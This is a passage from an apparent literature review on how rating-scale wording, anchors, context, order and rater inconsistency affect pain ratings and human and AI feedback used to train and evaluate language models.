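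Average ratings hardly differed. For the worst pain of the past 24 hours, the mean was 6.30 with the standard label and 6.45 with the new one, and for current pain the means were 4.36 and 4.34. But ratings under the new label correlated more strongly with answers to related questions (p = 0.005 for the overall difference). These are the correlations for patients' ratings of their average pain:

| Related question | "As bad as you can imagine" | "Extremely severe pain" |
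|---|---|---|
| Pain compared with a typical day | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pain compared with other people's | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fatigue | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Depression | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The pattern was the same for worst, least and current pain, although the differences for fatigue, anxiety and comparison with other people were not statistically significant on their own.

If imagination explained the label's effect on ratings, the effect should have varied with how imaginative people were. Tin and colleagues found no sign that it did, but their test was weak. They asked only whether participants considered themselves creative and whether they regularly did creative work, and three-quarters said they were creative. The answers probably could not be used to identify people with unusually vivid imaginations.

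The spread of the ratings also fits the imagination theory poorly. If the standard label had lowered the correlation with depression from 0.44 to 0.32 simply by adding random differences between people, the standard deviation of the average-pain ratings would have risen from 2.05 to about 2.8. It was actually 1.94. Another possible explanation is that people treat "extremely severe" much as they treat the labels on other symptom scales, so a habit of rating high or low carries over from one question to the next. That would raise the correlations even if the pain ratings were no more accurate.

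The trial shows that a few words can change what a rating correlates with, but it doesn't show why, or that patients now agree on what a 10 means. Tin and colleagues recommend dropping references to imagination from pain scales. That seems reasonable, since the change is easy to make and the similar averages give no reason to move the existing cut-offs for mild, moderate and severe pain.

Larger changes in wording can change average ratings. Tin and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which 100 dental patients marked their pain on lines with different top labels, including "troublesome", "unbearable" and "worst pain imaginable". Ratings fell as the top label became more extreme, as the first formula above predicts. However, the original report included no significance tests.

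Patients also find some top labels easier to use than others. In *Preference for Different Anchor Descriptors on Visual Analogue Scales among Japanese Patients* (2014), Yokobe, Kitahara and colleagues gave 183 people with chronic pain a sheet with four lines, each with a different top label, and asked which were easiest to answer. About 70% put "worst pain you have ever experienced" in first or second place, compared with 17% for "worst pain imaginable". Some patients said they had recalled a pain they had actually had instead of imagining a new one.

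Ratings can be inaccurate even when a label is easy to use, and a label based on experience ties the scale to each patient's medical history. The choice of label also affected comparisons between groups. With "worst pain bearable", the median mark was 59 mm for patients over 60 and 61.5 mm for younger ones. With "worst pain you have ever experienced", the medians were 73 and 55.5 mm. A hospital using the first label would conclude that the two age groups had similar pain, while one using the second would conclude that the older patients had much more. Yokobe and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of wording, because all four lines were on the same sheet and patients could see their earlier marks.

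### The pull of an irrelevant number

In the classic 1974 demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman had people spin a rigged wheel and then estimate how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65.

Lewinson and Katz (2020), in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, adapted the anchoring experiment to pain. Their 385 online participants read about Steve, who has had chronic leg pain since a car crash. Some then spun a virtual wheel that always stopped at 8, and others spun one that always stopped at 2. Both groups said whether Steve's typical pain was above, below or equal to their number, and then rated it from 0 to 10. The median rating was 8 in the group that got 8 and 6 in the group that got 2. It was 7 among people who spun a wheel of letters and also among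 people who spun no wheel.

Some of this effect may come from participants copying the number on the wheel. After the wheel stopped at 8, 39% of participants rated Steve's pain exactly 8, compared with 18% of those whose wheel had letters. But only 3% of those who saw a 2 answered 2, so most of the low group must have adjusted their answers rather than repeated the number. The evidence that high numbers raise ratings is weaker than it looks from the medians, because the high group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who spun no wheel.

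Lewinson and Katz found a clear effect only among participants who said that the wheel's number had influenced them. Earlier anchoring studies had also found an effect in people who denied any influence. Lewinson and Katz point out that participants may have noticed that their rating was close to the number and concluded that it must have influenced them.

People who had already given a rating were less influenced by a new number. When the participants who had first rated Steve without a wheel later spun an 8 and rated him again, their median stayed at 7. Lewinson and Katz describe a similar result from a 2011 experiment by Riva and colleagues with 423 health professionals. One group rated a patient's headache from a written description, then learned the patient's own rating and rated the pain again, and they tended to keep their first rating or change it too little. The other group gave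 a rating only after learning the patient's, and tended to agree with it. Rating first may therefore protect people from an irrelevant number like the wheel's, but it can also lead them to ignore relevant information like the patient's own rating.

In these experiments, people judged someone else's pain, so the results do not show that a random number changes how patients rate their own. This makes them a closer match for AI feedback, where raters always judge something other than their own feelings. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, expect anchoring to become a problem as developers ask people to check labels suggested by a language model. Having raters record their own judgment before they see the suggestion should help, but they may then anchor on that judgment and be slow to accept a correction.

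### Sliders and their starting positions

An online slider shows every respondent a starting value, because its marker has to start somewhere. If the marker starts in the middle and a respondent leaves it there, the researcher cannot tell whether they meant a middling answer or skipped the question.

Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, asked 222 people to mark given percentages, such as 67%, on an unmarked line. Some clicked on an empty line, as on a visual analogue scale, while others dragged a marker that started at the left, in the middle or at the right. Clicking gave smaller errors, and the errors varied less from person to person. The task tests only the final step of rating, placing a known answer on the line. It can't show how far a starting position sways people who are still making up their minds, for whom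 anchoring should be strongest.

The starting position itself has been studied less. The literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* found only one study of its effect on data quality. In that study, starting in the middle or on the right led to more skipped questions and more biased answering styles than starting on the left. Earlier work cited in *Slider versus Likert scales* found that tick marks along a slider can also attract answers. For a developer collecting ratings, the safer choice is a line that raters click, with no starting marker or tick marks.

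### From the rating screen to the trained model

Kern and colleagues went further and trained models on labels from different versions of the same task. In late 2022, they had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly gave each person one of five layouts. All five used the same definitions. Raters who saw both questions on a single screen applied the hate speech label 26.8% of the time. That figure was 33.5% for raters who checked all their tweets for hate speech before going back to check for offensive language. The rate for offensive language ranged from 51.6% on the single screen to 59.0% when raters checked all their tweets for offensive language first.

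The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from Google, on the labels from each layout. Accuracy at spotting offensive language ranged from 77% to 80% on a shared test set, averaged over ten training runs and giving offensive and inoffensive tweets equal weight. The researchers also measured how often the trained models agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The four models trained on split-screen labels agreed closely about offensive language, at 0.86 to 0.90, but the single-screen model agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. The single-screen layout therefore affected what the model learned about offensive language. For hate speech, no layout stood out in this way.

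This experiment varied screens and question order, not end labels or numbers, and it trained classifiers rather than reward models. A reward model could pick up the effects of a scale's wording in the same way. To test this, researchers could train a reward model twice on the same responses, once with ratings collected under each of two end labels. More recent experiments have varied the scale itself but have not trained a model on the resulting scores.

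The numbers printed on a scale probably affect how people rate. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes a 1991 experiment in which respondents saw the same end labels with either the numbers 0 to 10 or -5 to +5. They chose the lower half of the scale less often when it had negative numbers, because they took a negative number to mean the opposite of a quality and not just its absence.

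### How AI graders respond to the scale

AI graders make much larger experiments possible. Jo and colleagues had five models score 11,700 texts for toxicity, sentiment or political leaning on 16 scales that differed in length, in whether they included negative numbers, and in whether they allowed fractions. They converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one of these features. On average, changing one feature moved scores by about 0.10 and shifted about 20% of texts to a different category (low, middle or high).

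Rounding explains some of the movement. A grader that would give a text 0.25 has to choose between 0 and 0.5 on a three-point scale. As expected, switching between fractions and whole numbers moved scores more on the shortest scales (0.146) than on the longest (0.078). But the share of texts that changed category stayed at 18% to 20% on scales of every length, so rounding cannot explain all of the movement.

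Toxicity scores were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Negative numbers caused much of this instability. Sentiment runs from negative to positive, so a zero in the middle makes sense, but toxicity has no opposite. On a scale from -5 to +5, the models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", which converts to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, or moderately toxic. This resembles the human respondents' reluctance to use negative numbers.

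In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten AI graders with human ratings from 1 to 7 and found the same problem. Changing only the scale could move a grader's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the -3 to 3 scale. Without it, the choice of scale changed toxicity ratings by 0.07 points on average. Across all their designs for sentiment and toxicity, the graders' averages were 0.11 points from the human ones, so a sensible scale can give good results.

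*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested scales for judging a chatbot's responses, a task closer to what reward models need. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the same answers on 13 numerical ranges, with the same instructions each time. After conversion to a common range of 0 to 100, 14.2% of scores were more than 10 points away from the same answer's score on a 0 to 5 scale. Gaps this large were more common for tasks that call for judgment, such as writing (19.9%), than for those with checkable answers, such as mathematics (11.8%).

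Developers are unlikely to use several of these ranges. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 16.0% on a range from 6 to 7. This is probably because the grader tends to give round numbers. If it gives an excellent answer a 7 instead of a 7.2, the converted score is 80 instead of 100. But scores also differed between ordinary ranges. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average score was 97.4 on the 0 to 5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 scales.

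Some of this movement may not come from the scale. Kim and colleagues used the range from 0.74 to 1.48 in two comparisons, and on Arena-Hard, 28.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points in one comparison and 13.8% in the other. Scores may therefore change quite a lot when the same grader runs again. Steady answers on one scale also don't rule out an effect of the scale, since a grader can give different but equally steady answers on another. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) recommends testing for both effects, by repeating one design and by changing the design while keeping the model and the items fixed.

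No single range is best for every purpose. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. The average human and average model scores agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale, although the best scale varied between tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that model ratings were closer to human ratings when the models used scales of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 than when they used 1 to 7. The findings may not conflict, because Li and colleagues changed the scale for both people and models, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed it only for the models and compared them with human ratings on a 1 to 7 scale.

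A developer who uses one scale throughout can tolerate a shift that affects all responses equally, because it leaves their order unchanged. Combining datasets that use different scales is riskier, because doubling scores from a 0 to 5 scale does not make them equivalent to scores from a 0 to 10 scale.

### Labels with examples

An end label could name a specific event instead of an imagined extreme. Griffin and colleagues suggest developing pain scales with concrete examples suited to each condition, but they did not test one. About 39% of their patients thought their examples conveyed their pain better than the number alone, and 19% thought they conveyed it worse. Good examples are hard to choose. Patients rated muscle cramp anywhere from 1 to 10, so it would be useless as a label, and many patients have no experience of childbirth. Training patients on a standard set of painful stimuli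 would avoid the need to imagine anything, and Griffin and colleagues cite early evidence that such training improves pain ratings in trials.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested something close to labels with examples on AI graders. Their long prompt described points along the scale and included sample sentences with their human ratings. They preferred sentences on which people agreed and whose average ratings were close to the points they illustrated. With this prompt, the typical error in a grader's average toxicity rating fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points, and agreement with human ratings rose from 0.910 to 0.941. Sentiment ratings, which were already accurate, did not improve.

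Much of the gain came from reducing the confusion caused by the scale from -3 to 3, which a developer could avoid using. The long prompt also included scoring principles and a step-by-step procedure, so the examples may not account for all of the gain. Jo and colleagues found that a rubric with detailed criteria for each aspect of toxicity did almost nothing to stabilize scores across scales. The two results are compatible if graders already know what toxicity is but need rated examples, rather than a list of criteria, to learn what a 3 means.

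## How neighbouring items and repetition change a rating

Raters learn what a 3 or a 7 means partly from labels and examples, and partly from the other items they rate. The same response may therefore seem better among poor responses than among excellent ones. A rater may also score the same response differently on two occasions. Pain researchers have studied both problems and developed a test to screen trial participants by how consistently they rate.

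### Range and rank

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, predicts how a rating depends on the other items a person has seen. It treats a rating as an average of two positions. The range position is how far the item lies along the range from the lowest item to the highest. The rank position is the share of the other items that rank below it.

```
rating = 10 × [ w × range position + (1 - w) × rank position ]
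range position = (value - lowest) / (highest - lowest)
rank position = (number of items it beats) / (number of other items)
```

Suppose w is 0.5, so that range and rank count equally, and a rater scores an item with a value of 5 in two different sets:

| Items in the set | Range position of the 5 | Rank position of the 5 | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 6.3 |
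| 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.8 |

The item lies halfway between 1 and 9 in both sets. But it ranks above three of the other four items in the first set and only one in the second, so its rating is 2.5 points lower in the second set.

The mix of items also affects the average rating. Rank positions always average 0.5, so the average rating depends on how close the mean value is to the top of the range. The values 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 and the values 3, 4, 5, 7, 11 both have a mean of 6, but when range and rank are weighted equally, their average ratings are 5.6 and 4.4. If people rated each item by its distance from the average of the set, the two average ratings would be the same.

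Watkinson, Wood and colleagues (2013), in *Pain ratings reflect cognitive context*, tested the theory with painful pressure. Participants rated three blocks of 11 different pressures from 0 to 10, and the mix of pressures varied between participants. In one study, participants rated a given pressure higher when it ranked higher in their mix. In another, ratings were higher when most of the pressures were relatively intense, even though the mean pressure was the same. The theory predicts both results, but the simpler idea that people compare each pain with the average does not explain the second. Context also affects how much people will pay to avoid pain, so its effect isn't limited to rating scales.

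If the theory also holds for AI feedback, pooling ratings across sets is riskier than comparing them within one set. Within a set, a better response has both a higher range position and a higher rank, so its neighbours can't make its rating lower than a worse response's. But an item with a value of 7 in the second set above gets a rating of 6.3, the same as an item with a value of 5 in the first. A reward model trained on both sets would learn to treat the two as equally good.

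### When moderate pain feels pleasant

*The importance of context* (Leknes, Berna and colleagues, 2013) reports a more surprising effect. The researchers gave 16 healthy volunteers the same moderately painful heat in two sessions. In the control session, each stimulus was equally likely to be moderate pain or harmless warmth, so moderate pain was the worse outcome. In the relief session, the alternative was intense pain, so moderate pain was the better outcome. Participants saw a warning that warmth or intense heat was coming, and an arrow appeared as the heat began if it was moderate instead.

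Participants marked how each stimulus felt on a line from "very painful" to "very pleasant", which the researchers converted to a scale from -5 to +5. Ratings of the moderate heat averaged -1.2 in the control session and +1.1 in the relief session. When participants rated after each session how painful the moderate heat had been, the average was 5.3 for the control session and 3.4 for the relief session.

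Range-frequency theory predicts the direction of this change but not its size. If participants compared the moderate heat only with the other heat in the same session, they would rate its pain 10 in the session where it was at the top of the range and 0 in the session where it was at the bottom. Presumably they also compared it with pains from outside the experiment.

Skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, was lower during the moderate heat in the relief session, as was activity in some brain regions associated with pain. This suggests that the context changed the pain itself and not only the number, in which case people were correctly reporting a different feeling. The physical evidence is limited, since the skin measurements covered only 12 people and a search of the whole brain found no significant reduction in activity. Even if the explanation is right for pain, it gives AI developers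 little reassurance, because a response has the same text whatever the rater saw before it.

The experiment also changed participants' expectations and the possible outcomes at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Leknes and colleagues predicted that the effect would shrink or disappear if all three heat levels came in the same session.

Expecting strong pain can also raise pain ratings. In *Local brain oscillations and interregional connectivity differentially serve sensory and expectation effects*, Bott, Nickel and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people weak or strong painful heat after a cue that was right 75% of the time. Participants rated the same heat as more painful after a cue for strong pain. They had to work out which stimulus they had received, whereas volunteers in the relief experiment knew from the arrow. People may rely on their expectations when they are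 unsure what they felt, and compare the pain with those expectations when they know. *Boundary effects of expectation in human pain perception* tested a related hypothesis, that a cue has less influence when the pain is very different from what it signalled. Ratings followed a curve rather than a straight line as the gap between cue and stimulus grew.

### Screening patients for steady ratings

Pain trials often fail to show that a drug works even when other evidence suggests it does. One suspected cause is inconsistent rating, since patients whose ratings vary a lot before treatment tend to report more improvement on a placebo. The Focused Analgesia Selection Test (FAST) is meant to identify people who rate consistently. In the usual version, a heated probe on the forearm delivers seven temperatures seven times each, in mixed order, and the person rates the pain each time. The score, R²,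 is the share of the variation in ratings explained by a curve based on temperature. It is 1 if the ratings follow the curve exactly and 0 if they are unrelated to temperature. *NEO6860, modality-selective TRPV1 antagonist*, a trial of an arthritis drug, set 0.65 as the lowest acceptable score.

In an early study of 88 people with arthritis, those who scored higher also reported a larger increase in pain after climbing stairs, which is some evidence that the score matters outside the laboratory. But the score is only moderately reliable, according to *Test–retest and interrater reliability of experimental within-subject variability of pain reports* (Agostinho, Shani and colleagues, 2024). It also doesn't seem to reflect a general skill at rating. *No Relationships Between the Within-Subjects’ Variability of Pain Intensity Reports* found no link between how steadily people rated pain and how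 steadily they rated other bodily sensations.

Milde, Brinskelle and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations in the Assessment of Pain Reporting Reliability*, then asked whether FAST measures steadiness at all. They gave it to 55 healthy volunteers, using temperatures from 43 to 50 °C. The median score was 0.65, so about half of these people would have fallen short of the arthritis trial's minimum.

Some people may have scored badly because the heat didn't hurt them enough. Only 47% of the stimuli fell between the person's pain threshold and the most heat they could tolerate, and a third were below the threshold. People with higher pain thresholds scored lower, by about 0.05 for each 2.9 °C, although the 95% interval ran from almost zero to 0.09.

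This can happen because the score depends on how much a person's average ratings differ between temperatures, as well as on how steady their ratings are. Suppose two people are equally steady, and each person's ratings of any one temperature have a standard deviation of 10 points. The first feels a clear difference between the seven temperatures, and their average ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Temperature then accounts for 400 / (400 + 100), or 80%, of the variance in their ratings. The second barely feels the cooler stimuli, and their average ratings have a standard deviation of only 10 points. Temperature then accounts for 100 / (100 + 100), or 50%, of the variance, and this person fails the test.

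A simpler measure, the spread of a person's ratings for the same temperature, would have a different bias. It would favour people who felt little pain, because ratings varied least when the heat was below their pain threshold.

Ratings were also higher just after the probe moved. The researchers shifted it to fresh skin after every 14 stimuli, as the protocol requires, to stop the skin from getting used to the heat. The first rating at a new site was about 33 points higher on the 100-point scale than the first rating in a block with no move, and the second was about 19 points higher. Leaving out the first two stimuli at each site raised the median FAST score from 0.65 to 0.81. If fresh skin was more sensitive, people had been getting lower FAST scores for reporting a real change in their pain. The exclusion had a large effect on the scores, but this analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

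Milde and colleagues recommend choosing temperatures to suit each person's pain range. Otherwise, a trial that screens with FAST could exclude people for being less sensitive to heat and then report results for a group that doesn't represent its patients.

### Training people to rate pain

A trial could train unsteady raters instead of excluding them. *Accurate pain reporting training diminishes the placebo response* (Treister, Lawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of such training in people with painful nerve damage from diabetes. Of the 51 who completed the study, 28 received training and 23 did not. In each training session, a machine pressed on the participant's thumbnail 48 times, at six strengths that staff had adjusted to that person's pain range. The participant then looked at a plot of their ratings, and staff pointed out any that were far from the others for the same pressure.

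The average R² rose from 0.52 in the first session to 0.64 in the third, though only 15 people attended a third session. Everyone then took a placebo and pregabalin, an established drug for nerve pain, in random order for 10 to 13 days each. On the placebo, trained patients' reported pain fell by an average of 0.29 points, compared with 1.48 points for untrained patients (p = 0.018).

Across the whole trial, pregabalin beat the placebo by only 0.12 points on the main measure (p = 0.73). A smaller placebo response should make a drug's effect easier to see, and the drug did do somewhat better among trained patients, with a standardized effect of 0.31 compared with -0.21 among untrained ones. But these groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. By the end of the study, about five weeks after training, trained patients no longer had significantly higher R² scores.

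It is also unclear why the placebo response was smaller. The trained patients had spent several sessions discussing the accuracy of their ratings with staff, and the untrained patients had no similar sessions. The discussions may have made the trained patients more cautious about reporting improvement without making them better at noticing it. A future trial could give the control group the same number of sessions without feedback on their ratings.

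Training AI raters this way would be harder. A pain researcher can check ratings against the pressure the machine applied, but there is no such measurement of how helpful a response is. The feedback would have to come from the opinions of the developer or other raters, so the training might teach people to agree with those opinions rather than judge more accurately.

### Order effects in labelling

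Similar order effects occur when people label text. One annotator working on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to score texts as less subjective after several highly subjective ones. Range-frequency theory predicts this effect, although the report is only one person's impression. The question-order effect that Kern and colleagues found had also appeared in an earlier experiment. Raters in that experiment labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when the hate speech question was on the same screen, but only 33.8% with one particular ordering of the two questions.

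An earlier item can pull a rating towards it, which is called assimilation, or push it away, which is called contrast (*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*). *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* found both at once when people rated faces for attractiveness. For each point by which the previous rating was above average, the next was 0.21 points higher than it should have been. But the previous face itself had a contrast effect, so an attractive face made the next one seem less attractive. Attractive faces tend to get high ratings, so the two effects partly cancel out. A developer who looked only at the overall effect of order could therefore underestimate both.

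The start of a batch is a problem even for an ideal rater. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which online workers saw items one at a time and had to say which tenth of the whole set each belonged to. They couldn't go back and change an answer. A worker who sees the items in random order and knows nothing else about the set has to estimate an item's final position from the items so far:

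```
estimated position = k / (t + 1)
t = items seen so far, k = the item's rank among them, counting from the worst
```

The best estimate for the first item is 50%, however good it is. The best of the first three gets 75%, and no item can reach 95% until the worker has seen 19 items. If AI raters judge responses partly by rank, an excellent response will score lower early in a batch than later. Showing raters a practice set that covers the full range of quality should reduce this effect.

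Developers can also give each rater a different random order, as the Estonian team did. This spreads order effects across all the responses, which turns a bias into noise but doesn't remove it. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* suggests measuring the size of order effects by having people rate the same items twice, sometimes in the same order and sometimes in a new one. If ratings change more when the order is new, the order caused the extra change.

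Comparing responses side by side gives both the same context, but raters still change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When they had originally called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, or 59%. Choosing at random would produce at least that much agreement nearly a quarter of the time. In the other 46 cases, they preferred the same response 74% of the time. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments, which gives cleaner data but leaves out the close comparisons.

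### What inconsistent ratings mean

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on some policy issues, many people's answers at one time barely correlated with their answers at another. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI feedback. It sorts ratings into four categories and uses them to classify 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In each case, the same person had given two scores at least 15 points apart to the same response to the same prompt.

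| Category | Meaning | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | The rating process has failed, for example because the rater misread the response | A response that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
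| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though here an unsettled one | A response agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

The researchers picked these cases because the scores disagreed, so the table leaves out every rating that people repeated consistently. The 57% is therefore not the share of all PRISM ratings that express no opinion. The cases also aren't all independent, since a greeting with three different scores can supply three pairs.

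The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly have an opinion about. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to help assign cases to those categories.

Another possible explanation for a greeting scored 10 and then 100 is that the rater was quite sure the reply was fine but didn't know what number a fine reply to "Hello" deserves. In that case, the rater's reporting function (how they turn an opinion into a number) changed while their opinion stayed the same. The context may also have changed. The researchers matched the prompt, the response and the model, but not the rest of the conversation or the other responses the rater had recently seen. Under range-frequency theory, the same greeting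 could get a high score after a run of bad responses and a low one after a run of good ones.

### How similar the paired items were

Ghafouri and colleagues also give broader figures for inconsistency, which are easy to misread. They counted two similar prompts rated by the same person as an inconsistent pair if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of the similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and 26.6% of raters had at least one inconsistent pair. These percentages imply totals of about 683 similar pairs and 388 raters.

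Nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, and 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the rater scored different text, so a different score may have been reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many identical responses got consistent scores, so the 19.9% can't be converted into a rate of true inconsistency.

The figures for PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, look even worse. Every similar pair counted as inconsistent, as did 91% of raters. But prompts counted as similar if they scored at least 0.70 on a measure where 1 is identical, compared with 0.90 for PRISM. The researchers analysed seven pairs in detail and judged that four were not equivalent. For example, one prompt asked how a school records students' grades, while its partner asked what personal details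 the school keeps. The second got a higher average harm rating, 51 against 28, which seems sensible.

The three remaining pairs provide better evidence. Across their 281 pairs of ratings, 71% differed by no more than 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30. Two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average ratings of 80 and 65, and 24% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. But these requests weren't equivalent. One explicitly aimed to make the reactor more reactive quickly and the other to increase its power output, so some raters may have had a reason to find one more dangerous. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

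In a follow-up survey of 15 people, two (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores when only the wording changed.

Inattention probably doesn't explain all of the differences in PluriHarms, because the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks. Overall, the evidence shows that some raters give very different scores to the same or nearly the same item, but not how common this is in the data developers use.

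### Whether to screen AI raters

A developer could remove raters who often disagree with the majority, or raters who often disagree with themselves. These are very different policies. Suppose ten raters compare a short answer with a long one, and seven prefer the short one. At least three situations could produce this split:

| Raters | Expected split | Same choice when they repeat the comparison |
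|---|---|---|
| Seven always prefer the short answer and three always prefer the long one | 7 to 3 | 100% |
| Four always prefer the short answer and six choose at random | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| All ten choose the short answer 70% of the time | 7 to 3 | 58% |

Removing the three raters who disagreed would make the data unanimous, whatever caused the disagreement. If all the raters have firm preferences, this discards a real minority view. If some choose at random, it removes about half of the random choices and keeps those that happened to match the majority. We can distinguish these situations only by repeating the comparison. Screening raters for agreement is therefore a poor way to remove noise, especially on questions of taste or values, where people have good reason to disagree.

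Screening raters for agreement with themselves is safer, but it can favour one opinion. In PluriHarms, the half of raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues measured as more consistent rated harm about 13 points higher than the other half. Filtering out the less consistent half would therefore make the average judgment stricter. Age, education, politics and other characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

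However, this measure of consistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random selections of their ratings. It does not use repeated items. A rater who distinguishes mild privacy problems from serious ones can therefore look less consistent than one who condemns them all equally. As with FAST, a score intended to measure steadiness partly measures something else, which may explain some of the 13-point gap.

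The effect of filtering on final labels is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They write that removing inconsistent raters changed the result for 18.6% of prompts. But their more detailed account lists 17 changed prompts when they used only the more consistent raters, and 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% may combine the two groups, since 28 changes among about 150 prompts would give that percentage. If so, removing inconsistent raters changed about 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues don't compare this with the number of changes from removing a random half of the raters, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

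A developer who wants to screen raters should therefore start by repeating identical items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank the others. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% margin of error on that 80% consistency rate is about 18 percentage points.

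Which items are repeated matters as much as how many. If one rater's repeats are mostly close calls and another's are mostly obvious, the first will look less reliable even if both are equally careful. Giving all raters the same mix of easy and hard repeats would avoid this, much as adjusting the heat to each patient would improve FAST. Giving less weight to an unreliable rater's judgments is less drastic than discarding them, and a developer can set the weight separately for each type of question.

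Repeating items can't reveal that a rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" while others take it to mean "informative". When an item is repeated within a few days, a changed answer mostly reflects unsteadiness or context, but over months it may also reflect a slow change in the rater's standards.

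## How raters' standards change over time

A person's standards can change even when the thing they are rating does not. Suppose a patient rates their chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable, and then has a kidney stone that hurts more than anything they had imagined. Their back hurts as much as before, but they now rate the pain 3. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain recalibration, a change in what a person means by a given point on the scale. If the patient rates pain as a share of the worst pain they can imagine, that worst pain is now about two-thirds more intense than it was.

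### Standards, priorities and concepts

Recalibration is one kind of response shift, a change in self-report caused by new standards, priorities or concepts rather than a change in the person's condition. Sprangers and Schwartz set out this account in 1999. Priorities change when, for example, someone disabled by a car crash starts to give relationships more weight than physical abilities in judging their quality of life. Concepts change when someone who has been through depression starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

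Later researchers disagreed about where response shift happens. In 2004, Rapkin and Schwartz placed it in how people think when they answer a question. A patient might stop comparing their pain with the worst they had ever felt and start comparing it with what their doctor told them to expect. Oort defined response shift more formally in 2005, by whether the same condition still produces the same score. Vanier and colleagues build on this, saying that response shift occurs whenever the change in a score is not fully explained by the change in what the score is supposed to measure. They treat changed standards, priorities and concepts as possible causes of response shift rather than types of it. Their definition is clearer but hard to apply, because nobody can directly observe the change in a patient's pain.

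Recalibration can hide a real improvement. Suppose a chatbot's responses improve from 60 to 75 on some fixed measure of quality, while the best response a rater can imagine rises from 100 to 125:

```
first rating                            = 10 × 60 / 100 = 6
later rating                            = 10 × 75 / 125 = 6
later responses, by the old standard    = 10 × 75 / 100 = 7.5
earlier responses, by the new standard  = 10 × 60 / 125 = 4.8
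```

The rating stays at 6 although quality has risen by a quarter. The developer could discover this by asking the rater to score the earlier responses again. Those responses would now get 4.8, so the improvement is 1.2 points on the rater's new scale, or 1.5 on the old one.

### Asking patients to rate the past again

Patients can't feel their earlier pain again, so researchers ask them to rate it from memory. The method comes from a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than before it, yet said in interviews that it had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that participants had become stricter about what counted as dogmatic. They proposed that people rate both their current and earlier selves after a programme ends, so that both ratings use the same standard. The rating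 of the earlier self is called the then-test.

```
usual change     = score after - score given before
adjusted change  = score after - "before" score given afterwards
recalibration    = adjusted change - usual change
```

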